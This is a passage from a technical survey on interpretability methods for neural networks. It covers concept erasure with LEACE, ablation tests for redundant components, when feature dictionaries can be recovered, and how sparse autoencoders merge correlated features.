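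Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe will usually rely partly on spurious features, which merely correlate with the concept. Removing what the probe uses can therefore leave some of the concept in place while destroying features needed for the main task. Their criticism covers both nullspace projection and adversarial removal, in which one model is trained to recover the concept while another is trained to change the activations to prevent it.

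*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the sequence of projections with a single formula. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is

x′ = x − Δ · w·(x − x̄)/(w·Δ), with w = Cov(x)⁻¹Δ

where x̄ is the average activation and Δ is the difference in means. LEACE thus measures the concept with the regression direction but subtracts it along the difference-in-means direction. In the overlap example, it removes c₁d₁ and leaves c₂d₂ intact. Simply projecting out one direction is generally a different operation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing along a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1.

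After LEACE, the average activation is the same with and without the concept. This guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, a property called linear guardedness. The guarantee holds because a linear probe's average output is now the same for both classes, and under a convex loss, such as the logistic or squared loss, always predicting that average is at least as good as predicting values that vary around it. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE changes the activations as little as possible, in expected squared distance, among all linear edits with an offset that meet the guarantee, but non-linear probes may still recover the concept.

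### Why erasure also removes correlated concepts

Linear guardedness requires removing part of every feature that correlates with the concept. In the earlier example with orthogonal directions, accented letters occurred in 80% of French texts and 20% of others, which gave Δ = d₁ + 0.6d₂. Without noise, LEACE subtracts Δ for each French text and leaves, apart from a constant,

(c₂ − 0.6c₁) d₂

Removing the French direction also removes 36% of the variance of the accented-letter feature, because their correlation is 0.6 and the share removed is its square. Any method that guarantees French can no longer be predicted from the activations has to alter this feature, because the feature would still predict French if left unchanged.

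The example also shows that the guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. French texts now have the value 0.4 with accents and −0.6 without, while other texts have 1 and 0. Both classes average 0.2, so no linear probe can lower the logistic loss. But a threshold at 0.2 perfectly separates texts with accents from those without, and guessing "French" for those with accents is right 80% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, the ranking score.

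A drop in a model's performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model used the concept, since it may have used a correlate. Knowing each text's label does not solve this. The version of LEACE for known labels subtracts the part of the activation that a regression on the concept predicts, which again includes 0.6d₂ for French. A joint regression on both labels would find d₁, and a researcher could then subtract only that direction. But French would remain predictable from the accents, so researchers have to choose between deleting the network's French feature and deleting all linear evidence of French.

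When a concept is described by several numbers, LEACE removes one direction for each independent way in which the activations covary with them, however weak the correlation. In a worked case in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), the concept had as many independent dimensions as the activation, and LEACE deleted everything, including factors that covaried only slightly with the concept.

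*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that erasing objects or styles from image generation models noticeably degraded other concepts, particularly those correlated with the target or not orthogonal to it. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label, which protects that label but not other correlated concepts that nobody has specified.

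### Tests that remain informative

Ablating a group of components together reveals a signal that single ablations miss, provided that the group includes every copy. Removing two of the ten copies and refitting lowers the score by only 0.002, and removing nine still leaves it at 0.909. Ablating pairs would therefore not reveal a signal with ten copies. Clustering components by correlation can suggest groups, but it also joins components that correlate for reasons other than redundancy.

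Gong and colleagues look for missing members of a redundant group by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the components already known to matter. They rank candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. In the ten-copies example, removing one component has an effect of 0.001 while the other nine are present and 0.909 once they are gone. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence is weaker on other circuits, where the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

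Large ablations can also cause damage just because of their size, so they need controls of the same size. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth and damage. Removing these matched sets did not reveal the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses random changes with the same size and position as the real ablation, and finds that compensation in an image model depends on what the removed block computed. The value that replaces the removed output also matters. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, because this changes the size of the activation most, and suggest holding the normalisation fixed.

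Testing both what a component can do alone and what the others lose without it distinguishes several cases that either test by itself would confuse. The table gives the share of the signal's variance explained in each case, with refitting. In the last row, the component under test contains only a disturbance with the same variance as the signal, and a second component contains the signal plus that same disturbance.

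| Component under test | Explained by it alone | Lost when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten noisy copies | 0.909 | 0.001 |
| One of ten independent, equal parts | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Unrelated to the signal | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | 0 | 0.500 |

The first column measures sufficiency and the second necessity. Redundant components are sufficient but not necessary, while a suppressor is necessary but not sufficient.

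Adding components one by one and plotting performance extends this comparison to groups. With copies, the curve starts at 0.909 and is almost flat after a few components, while with ten independent parts it rises by 0.1 with each one added. Repeating the measurement in several random orders, as Nanda and colleagues did with random subsets, shows whether the result depends on particular components. The k-sparse probes that Mueller and colleagues used give a similar curve for the best components.

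Stability selection tests whether a sparse probe would select the same components on different data. The researcher fits the lasso to many random subsamples, often half of the data each, and keeps the components that it selects in a large share of the fits. This filters out most components chosen by chance, but it can also reject every copy of a real signal. If the lasso selects one of ten copies at random each time, each copy appears in only about 10% of the fits and fails a threshold such as 60%. The researcher can solve this by first grouping correlated components and then counting how often the lasso selects any member of a group, since the group of copies then appears in every fit. A stably selected component may still track a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself, because a confounder in the full dataset is also present in the subsamples.

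## When a dictionary can be recovered from correlated features

Without labels, a researcher has to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. These directions form a matrix D, called the dictionary. Even when D is known, overlap between directions limits how well the researcher can find an activation's coefficients. Finding D itself depends on both this overlap and which features occur together.

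### Finding the coefficients with a known dictionary

If a dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many coefficient vectors produce the same activation. Requiring most coefficients to be zero can single out one of them. Donoho and Elad (2003) proved how few active features guarantee this. Let μ be the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute overlap between any two of its directions. If an activation combines k directions and

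k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other combination of k or fewer directions produces it.

To see why, suppose that two coefficient vectors, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference h has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies Dh = 0. Let hᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Taking the dot product of Dh with direction dᵢ gives

hᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) hⱼ

The sum has at most 2k − 1 terms, and each has absolute value at most μ|hᵢ|. So |hᵢ| ≤ (2k − 1)μ|hᵢ|, which is possible for a non-zero hᵢ only if k is at least ½(1 + 1/μ). If k is below this bound, h must be zero and the two vectors are the same. Donoho and Elad also showed that in this case, minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients finds the sparsest solution, and computers can do this efficiently.

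The bound allows few active features for dictionaries of realistic size. For m directions in n dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), known as the Welch bound. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of an activation in GPT-2 small, the lowest coherence is about 0.035, which allows 14 active features. A coherence of 0.15 allows only 3. If the directions are random, the largest of the 134 million pairwise overlaps is about 0.21, which allows 2. Sparse autoencoders often use dozens of latents per activation, more than the bound allows in any of these cases.

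No general bound based on coherence alone can allow more active features. For example, the four directions from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners have pairwise overlaps of −1/3 and add up to zero. Therefore d₁ + d₂ = −d₃ − d₄, so two different pairs of features give the same activation. For a coherence of 1/3, the bound is k < 2, which just excludes this case of k = 2.

### Typical combinations of features

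The coherence bound is low because it must hold for the worst choice of features. For random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical overlap is 0.036. If 100 features are active with strengths of 1 or −1 at random, the interference in a projection has a standard deviation of about 0.36. It would be 15 if all the overlaps were 0.15 and their contributions had the same sign. Recovery is therefore usually possible for randomly chosen features even when many more are active than the bound allows.

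Restricted isometry gives a guarantee for every combination without relying on the single largest overlap. It requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse coefficient vector:

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

In the version of the theorem that Levine presents, this must hold for all vectors with at most 2k non-zero entries, with δ below 1/√2 (about 0.71). Minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients then recovers every combination of k features exactly. A random dictionary has this property with high probability once n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). Four times as many dimensions thus allow roughly four times as many active features, whereas the coherence bound at best doubles. But nobody can check the property directly in a trained dictionary of this size, because for k = 14 it would mean testing about 10⁸⁸ sets of 28 directions.

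Co-firing makes the unfavourable combinations more common. Suppose ten features with pairwise overlaps of 0.3 are all active at strength 1. Projecting onto any one of them gives 3.7 instead of 1, and ‖Dc‖² is 3.7 times ‖c‖², so δ is at least 2.7. For ten random directions, δ would be about 0.24. In the word autoencoders described earlier, the large overlaps were concentrated among words that occur together, so results that assume randomly chosen features are too optimistic for such data.

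### What variance and independence can determine

The covariance of the activations does not determine the feature directions, but principal component analysis adds a rule that selects specific directions. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to the earlier ones. These components match the features only if the features are orthogonal and uncorrelated and have different variances.

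Even a weak correlation can move the components a long way. For two orthogonal features, the angle θ between the first component and the direction of the feature with more variance satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 Cov(c₁, c₂) / (Var(c₁) − Var(c₂))

If two features have variances of 1 and 0.8 and a covariance of 0.1, their correlation is only 0.11, but the first principal component is 22.5 degrees away from the stronger feature. If the variances are equal, any positive correlation puts the component 45 degrees from both features.

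Standard independent component analysis cannot return correlated coefficients. It first whitens the activations, which makes their covariance the identity matrix I, and then chooses a rotation R. Since RIRᵀ = I, the outputs are uncorrelated for any R. This is appropriate for independent sources, which are always uncorrelated.

Forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated also changes the estimated directions. Take two orthogonal features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. If one output equals c₁, the other must be proportional to c₂ − 0.6c₁, the part of c₂ that is uncorrelated with c₁. The activation is then

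c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ = c₁(d₁ + 0.6d₂) + (c₂ − 0.6c₁)d₂

The method assigns the first feature the direction d₁ + 0.6d₂, which is 31 degrees off and has the same bias as the difference in means. A rotation that divides the error equally leaves both directions 18 degrees off, with an overlap of 0.6. In that case, the method represents two orthogonal features that tend to fire together as two overlapping features that are uncorrelated.

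### Using sparsity to find the directions

Even when sparse features are correlated, the activations contain evidence of their directions. If the offset and noise are zero, an activation that contains only one feature lies on the line along that feature's direction. Even if two features occur together most of the time, the activations in which each occurs alone still lie on two lines.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, study a method that exploits this. The method selects the dictionary with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all those that reproduce the activations exactly with directions of length 1. They ask when the true dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that every small change to it increases the sum. This is weaker than full recovery, because an algorithm that starts close to the true dictionary will find it, but one that starts elsewhere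 may stop at a different minimum. The order and signs of the directions are always undetermined.

The case of two features shows what local recovery requires. Change the second direction from d₂ to d₂ − a d₁, where a is a small positive or negative number. To reproduce the same activations, the first coefficient must change as well:

c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ = (c₁ + a c₂)d₁ + c₂(d₂ − a d₁)

When the first feature is absent, its coefficient changes from zero to ac₂, which always increases the sum. When it is present, its coefficient may grow or shrink, and these changes cancel on average if positive and negative coefficients are equally common. The new second direction has length 1 − aκ, where κ is the overlap, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the second coefficient by 1 − aκ. This lowers the sum when a and κ have the same sign.

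The true dictionary is a local minimum if the increase is always larger than the saving. This requires |κ| to be smaller than the share of the second feature's total strength that occurs while the first is absent, and the same with the features exchanged. If a feature's strength doesn't depend on whether the other is present, the condition becomes

|κ| + P(first present | second present) < 1

The more often two features fire together, therefore, the less overlap between their directions the method tolerates. If the first feature is present in 20% of activations and independent of the second, the method tolerates overlaps up to 0.8. If the first is present in 80% of the activations that contain the second, it tolerates only 0.2. For independent features that are each present with probability p, the condition is |κ| < 1 − p, which matches the rule of thumb that Gribonval and Schnass found in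 simulations with two features. Recovery is harder in networks that give co-occurring features overlapping directions, because the overlap is larger and the limit on it is lower.

For larger dictionaries, Gribonval and Schnass proved local recovery when there are as many features as dimensions, the features occur independently and the overlaps are small enough. The number of activations needed is proportional to n log n, whereas earlier guarantees required exponentially many. *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for the same setting. It allows up to about 1/μ² active features on average, whereas an earlier result for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions allowed about 1/μ. In simulations with ten directions, the predicted boundary between success and failure agreed well with the observed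 one.

These theorems do not cover a typical sparse autoencoder, which has many more latents than dimensions and is trained on features that co-occur. Levine lists this case as an open problem. Solving it would mean showing how coherence, sparsity, sample size and the correlations between features determine when every optimal dictionary contains the true directions and when it merges some of them.

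### Why joint absence matters

Dorrell (2026) takes a different approach in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. Instead of assuming how the data arise, Dorrell derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The setting is close to the original recipe for a sparse autoencoder, with non-negative latents z, a learned offset and a penalty of 2λ times the sum of the latents. The only idealisation is that each activation gets its best possible latent values, without an encoder to limit them. At an optimum, every latent i must satisfy

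−cos θᵢ ∈ convex hull { z̄ / |min z̄| : zᵢ = 0 }

Here cos θᵢ contains the overlap between latent i's direction and each latent's direction, and z̄ contains each latent's value minus its average. The division is done separately for each latent. A convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of a group of points. In this case, the points are the activations in which latent i is off.

For two latents with overlap κ, the condition reduces to a range:

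smallest z₂ / average z₂ ≤ 1 − κ ≤ largest z₂ / average z₂

The smallest and largest values come only from activations in which the first latent is off, while the average covers all activations. The same must hold when the latents are swapped.

Each end of the range rules out one way of lowering the loss by mixing the latents. Adding a little of z₂ to z₁ increases z₁, but the offset can cancel the smallest amount added where z₁ was zero. If that amount is large, the remaining increase adds little to the loss. Subtracting a little of z₂ from z₁ would make z₁ negative where it was zero, so z₁ would need an added constant big enough to compensate for the largest z₂ found there. If z₂ gets large there, the constant raises the loss by more than the subtraction lowers it.

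The table applies the condition to pairs of features that have strength 1 when present, with one latent for each feature.

| Pattern | Both | Only first | Only second | Neither | Correlation | Overlaps that satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | All |
| Strongly correlated | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.80 | All |
| Correlated and common | 72% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 0.50 | −0.25 or higher |
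| Never both present | 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.43 | All |
| Never both absent | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | −0.43 | Only −0.43 |

The last two rows have the same correlation, but recovery fails at almost every overlap when the features are never absent together. This is because the dictionary can describe the same data with a smaller total activation. If the two directions are orthogonal and each feature has its own latent, the latents add up to 1.4 on average. The autoencoder can instead set its offset to d₁ + d₂ and use latents with directions −d₁ and −d₂, each active when its feature is absent. These add up to 0.6 on average. The strongly correlated features are recovered at every overlap because each still takes both of its values while the other is off.

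If feature strengths vary, features that are never absent together can meet the condition for recovery over a wider range of overlaps. For example, if each feature ranges from 0.4 to 2 times its average strength when the other is absent, the condition holds for every overlap from −1 to 0.6 and fails only for closely aligned directions. Dorrell trained dictionaries with two latents on independent features, on features that were never absent together, and on correlated features that were sometimes absent together. The latents mixed the features substantially only where the condition predicted mixing.

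### Where correlation still matters

Features that pass the test can still have tilted directions in the learned dictionary. Dorrell notes that correlated features mix slightly unless the sparsity penalty is negligible. For orthogonal features of strength 1, minimising the loss for small λ changes the second direction to d₂ + t d₁, where

t = λ · Cov(c₁, c₂) / (P(only second) · P(neither))

With the strongly correlated features in the table, the tilt t is about 9λ, or half a degree for λ = 0.001. The tilt is zero for independent features and grows rapidly as either probability in the denominator approaches zero, until the small-λ formula no longer applies. The tilt is therefore largest when correlation leaves few activations in which one feature or both are absent.

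The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. It uses the largest value of z₂ while the first latent is off, so a single unusual activation can make a pair of latents satisfy it, even if an autoencoder could lower its total loss by mixing the two latents and reconstructing that one activation badly. Satisfying the condition also doesn't establish that a dictionary contains the network's features. An autoencoder with too few latents can be forced to merge features, and one with spare latents can learn to represent combinations of features.

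Dorrell tested an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on the activations of GPT-2 small at layer 8. On text from its training collection, none of the 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 most active latents violated the condition. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text. On English text, a second latent was mostly active while the first was off, so the pair met the condition. On French text, the first latent was active so widely that the second never occurred without it. Most violations were nested in this way, with one latent active only when another was.

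Larger groups of features can violate the condition even when every pair satisfies it. Suppose that five features of strength 1 are mutually exclusive, each is present in 15% of activations, and the other four directions all point opposite to the first. Each of the four contributes 0.15 × (1 − κ), or 0.3, well below the limit of 1, but the limit applies to the sum for the whole group, which is 1.2. On code, Dorrell found groups of 20 to 25 latents that violated the condition although every pair in them satisfied it comfortably. The search covered only a small sample of groups, so it may have missed others.

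### Making sparse autoencoders more reproducible

If two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents, that is a practical sign of poor recovery. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) attribute part of this inconsistency to three properties of the usual TopK design, and change each one.

TopK keeps the largest positive values, so it needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a feature that can be positive or negative. Such a pair has a coherence of 1, for which the Donoho–Elad bound allows no active features. The first change is to keep the k values with the largest magnitudes, as earlier researchers had proposed.

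The second change penalises overlaps between latents that are likely to be active together. Full restricted isometry is impossible to check, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. Their approximate version takes two activations at a time and applies the condition to the set S of latents active in either. They measure how far a dictionary departs from it by

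R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

which is the sum of a latent's squared overlaps with the rest of the set, averaged over the set. In practice, they choose S as the 2k latents with the largest values before sparsification, since these are likely to interfere with one another. They use the same measure as the penalty during training.

The third change replaces the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents in one step, although with overlapping directions the right value for one latent depends on which others are active. The new encoder repeats

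z ← AbsTopK(Az + W(x − b))

five times, starting from zero. AbsTopK is the selection rule from the first change, and the learned matrix A lets each latent respond to the others.

Nelson and colleagues prove that if two autoencoders have very small reconstruction errors and their dictionaries satisfy the approximate condition, they learn nearly the same directions and latent values, up to order and sign. Features may be correlated, but no two may always occur together, and the strengths of the features in each active set must vary enough. After the paper was accepted, the researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, found that their original assumption about this variation was too weak, and replaced it.

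To measure reproducibility, they trained each design several times with different random seeds. They matched the latents of two runs by direction, then divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. A value of 1 means that the two runs have the same active latents on each input. The table compares artificial data made from random or clustered directions with activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. All the data have 768 dimensions, and each dictionary has 4,096 latents.

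| Autoencoder | Random directions | Clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Signed values | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Signed values and overlap penalty | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| All three changes | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The first change, allowing negative values, may help less in general than it does on the artificial data. The coefficients in those data are positive and negative equally often, so TopK would need 8,192 latents to represent the 4,096 directions, but it has only 4,096. On real activations, allowing negative values improved agreement for Pythia but hardly changed it for DINOv2, and it made reconstruction slightly worse for both.

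The overlap penalty had mixed results. In Pythia, it reduced R from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, but it also lowered the agreement between active latents from 0.63 to 0.53. When the latent values came from orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adds the best-fitting direction, instead of from the encoder, the penalty raised agreement from 0.40 to 0.47. The penalty seems to have made the dictionary easier to use without helping the encoder. R is also an average, so it can be low even if a few overlaps are large. For a set of 80 latents with an R of 0.114, δ could be as high as 3.

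The multistep encoder gave the lowest reconstruction errors on real activations, but also the lowest agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in optimisation. Even the multistep encoder's errors, 0.15 and 0.19 for activations scaled to length 1, are too large for the theorem to guarantee much similarity between two such autoencoders.

Two runs can learn similar directions but produce different latent values. With ordinary TopK on Pythia, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both. Nelson and colleagues prove that with some dictionaries, different sets of active latents can reconstruct the data equally well. For instance, if four directions lie in one plane, two different pairs can each produce any point in it.

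The artificial experiments varied the overlaps between directions but drew the coefficients independently and then kept the largest, so they did not test whether the three changes help when features fire together. Agreement between runs would not be enough to show that they help, because two features that always occur together can produce the same merged latent in every run.

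## How sparse autoencoders merge correlated features

An autoencoder can merge two features even if they don't always occur together. If it has fewer latents than there are features, or can use too few latents at once, mixing correlated features lowers its reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Minimising reconstruction error causes hedging, so better optimisation does not remove it, and a stronger sparsity penalty often doesn't either.

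### One latent for two features

Suppose two features, such as "punctuation mark" and "comma", have orthogonal directions d₁ and d₂, and the second occurs only with the first. 30% of activations contain only the punctuation feature, 10% contain both and the rest contain neither. Each feature has strength 1 when present. The autoencoder has a single latent, whose direction l has length 1 and serves as both encoder and decoder. It reconstructs an activation x as (l·x)l, with squared error ‖x‖² − (l·x)².

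If l equals d₁, the autoencoder reconstructs the punctuation feature perfectly but misses d₂ at every comma. The error is 1 in 10% of activations, so the expected error is 0.100. Now tilt l by an angle θ towards d₂. The error becomes sin²θ when only the punctuation feature is present and 1 − sin 2θ when both are, which gives

E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

For a small angle θ in radians, the first term grows by about 0.3θ², while the second falls by about 0.2θ, so a small enough tilt lowers the error. The expected error reaches its minimum of about 0.070 where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.3, at about 17 degrees. The error for the correct direction is more than 40% higher than this minimum.

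The tilt grows with the share of punctuation marks that are commas. If 10% of activations contain only the punctuation feature and 30% contain both features, the best angle is 40 degrees, close to the direction of their sum, and the error falls from 0.300 to 0.046. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss and found a single minimum between the two features in both cases.

They also trained single-latent autoencoders on activations with 50 dimensions. In one experiment, the first feature was present in 25% of activations, and the second in 20% of those. The formula predicts that the latent's component along d₂ should be 0.24 times its component along d₁. In the trained autoencoder, the ratio was about 0.25 in both the encoder and the decoder.

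### Why the mixing can be negative

The constant that a standard autoencoder adds to every reconstruction also affects how features mix. Suppose the latent is 1 exactly when the first feature is present. The best constant is then the average activation without that feature, and the best latent direction is the difference-in-means direction from the analysis of probes, d₁ + δd₂, where δ is positive for positively correlated features and negative for anti-correlated ones. A feature without its own latent biases the other latents in the same way that an unlabeled feature biases a probe. In practice the encoder direction also tilts, so the formula predicts the sign of the mixing more reliably than its size.

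Chanin and colleagues tested four relations between the features, with the first present in 25% of activations.

| Relation | Second present, with first | Second present, without first | What the latent mixes in | Does a sparsity penalty prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | Not needed |
| Second only with first | 20% | 0% | Positive part of d₂ | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive part of d₂ | Yes, if strong enough |
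| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative part of d₂ | No |

For independent features, the latent learned d₁ correctly, and the constant contained 0.2d₂, the second feature's average contribution. In the anti-correlated case, a constant of 0.2d₂ suits activations without the first feature but is too large for activations with it, where the second feature contributes only 0.1d₂ on average. The latent corrects this by subtracting some of d₂.

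### When a sparsity penalty helps

Commas never occur without the punctuation feature, so the latent is already active at every comma, and adding some of d₂ to its encoder does not make it fire more often. When the latent tilts by 17 degrees, its average value rises only from 0.40 to 0.41. Penalising this value with λ = 0.1 moves the best angle by less than 0.2 degrees.

When features are merely correlated, the penalty can keep a latent from mixing them because the second feature sometimes occurs without the first. If the latent for the first feature also responds to d₂, it can fire on those activations, which increases the penalty. In the experiment with positive correlation, the latent mixed the features at a penalty strength of 0.001 but learned d₁ correctly at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues note that this works only if the correlation is weak enough and the penalty strong enough.

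For anti-correlated features, a negative d₂ component in the encoder lowers the latent's value when both features are present. This component cannot switch the latent on, so a sparsity penalty does not discourage it.

Adding a second latent solved the problem for both positively correlated and anti-correlated features, even with the penalty at 0.001. Dorrell's small-penalty formula predicts that correlation still tilts the directions at full width, but by only about a hundredth of a degree for the positively correlated features. The large errors in these experiments therefore come from having one latent too few.

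### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old latent, so the old latent should change along the new latent's direction.

They first trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, then made a copy with 64 additional latents and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. Continuing to train the original as well prevents ordinary changes during training from counting as hedging. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two versions in the decoder direction of the original latent i. The hedging degree is

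h = (1/L) Σᵢ ( ‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖ )

where L is the number of original latents, P_new projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and P_rand projects onto 64 random directions. The subtraction is necessary because any 64 directions capture some of an arbitrary change. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, random ones capture about a sixth of its length. Chanin and colleagues used the decoder because absorption, the other main way in which an autoencoder distorts related features, changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

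They applied the measure to autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with widths from 128 to 65,536. The hedging degree was much higher in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but did not reach zero in any autoencoder. Layer and L0 had smaller effects. BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest values across a batch of activations instead of a fixed number for each activation, seemed to hedge more than autoencoders with a penalty on the latents' values. This fits the earlier finding that such a penalty can prevent positively correlated features from mixing.

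Part of the drop in measured hedging at larger widths may come from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents enlarges an autoencoder of width 128 by 50%, but one of width 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most latents in the wider autoencoder probably have little correlation with the few features added, so their average change would be small even if they still contained parts of other missing features. The measure is therefore better evidence that hedging occurs than of how much remains at a given width.

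In one example, the researchers added a latent to an autoencoder with 8,192, and the new latent learned to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The attribute can also describe other things, so the existing latent relates to the new one roughly as punctuation marks relate to commas.

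### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five orthogonal features, each present in 40% of activations, so that an activation contained two on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

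With an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five directions. The researchers then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature's direction, but no component of one another's. When the correlation was −0.4, the acquired component was negative, and without correlation the latents did not mix features. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

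A low L0 causes merging for nearly the same reason as a missing latent. In the one-latent example, the autoencoder can never represent the comma feature separately. With a low L0, it has a latent for every feature but can't activate all of them when many features are present. An active latent can then reduce the error by including part of a feature that was left out.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the expected squared error. The proof covers orthogonal features and a TopK autoencoder that uses the same vectors to encode and decode. Start with the correct dictionary and tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, so that its direction becomes (dᵢ + εdⱼ)/√(1 + ε²). In some activations, both features are present with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but TopK selects latent i and leaves out latent j. The squared error in the plane of the two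 directions is then

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

At ε = 0, this has slope −2mᵢmⱼ. In all other activations, the tilt changes the error only in proportion to ε². The expected error therefore falls for a small enough ε whenever some activations contain more features than the autoencoder can use. Gradient descent that starts at the correct dictionary will then move away from it.

The proof omits the learned constant, so it implies positive mixing even for anti-correlated features. According to a remark after the proof, the sign reverses for such features, as it did in the experiment, but this does not follow from the proof as written. Including a constant can explain the reversal. The constant supplies the average missing amount of dⱼ, and the remainder is positive in some activations and negative in others. Latent i then lowers the error by mixing in dⱼ with the same sign as the correlation between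 the latent's value and this remainder.

### Why reconstruction can favour the wrong dictionary

In a larger experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 100-dimensional activations from 50 orthogonal features with random correlations. The most common feature fired with probability 34.5% and the rarest with probability 5%, and an activation contained 11 features on average. The researchers trained autoencoders with 50 latents at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18.

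At 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the most distorted. At 18, it also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

The researchers then built an autoencoder from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 new samples, it had a mean squared error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder, which had the wrong directions, had an error of 2.73 at the same sparsity, 44% less.

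This undermines a common way to compare autoencoder designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at each L0. In the experiment with 50 features, the true dictionary had a higher error than the trained ones at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1, the trained latents barely resembled any feature, yet they reconstructed the activations better than the true dictionary did. A method that found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse on such a plot than a method that mixed the features.

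Merging correlated features can reduce a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. Suppose that 40% of activations contain only feature d₁, 40% contain d₁ + d₂ and the rest are empty, and that the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time. The correct dictionary, with latents along d₁ and d₂, has an expected squared error of 0.4, while a dictionary with latents along d₁ and d₁ + d₂ has zero error. Reconstruction error is a fair basis for comparing dictionaries only if the autoencoder can use enough latents to represent all the features in an activation.

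### Choosing an L0

Setting the L0 too low early in training can leave an autoencoder with incorrect latents even after the L0 is corrected. In the setting with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two autoencoders whose L0 moved gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and then stayed there for 5,000. The one that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

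The researchers suggest that the latents learned at a low L0 form a local minimum that training cannot easily escape. When L0 is too low, minimising reconstruction error pushes training towards mixed latents, but there is no equivalent pressure towards a particular wrong solution when L0 is too high. Training continued for only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, so the experiment does not establish that the damage is permanent, but it does suggest starting with a high L0 and lowering it.

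The best L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. In another experiment, the autoencoder had only 25 latents for the 50 features. Activations contained 7.6 of the 25 most common features on average, and the latents were cleanest near that L0. Even there, they contained parts of the other 25 features, because the autoencoder had too few latents to represent every feature separately.

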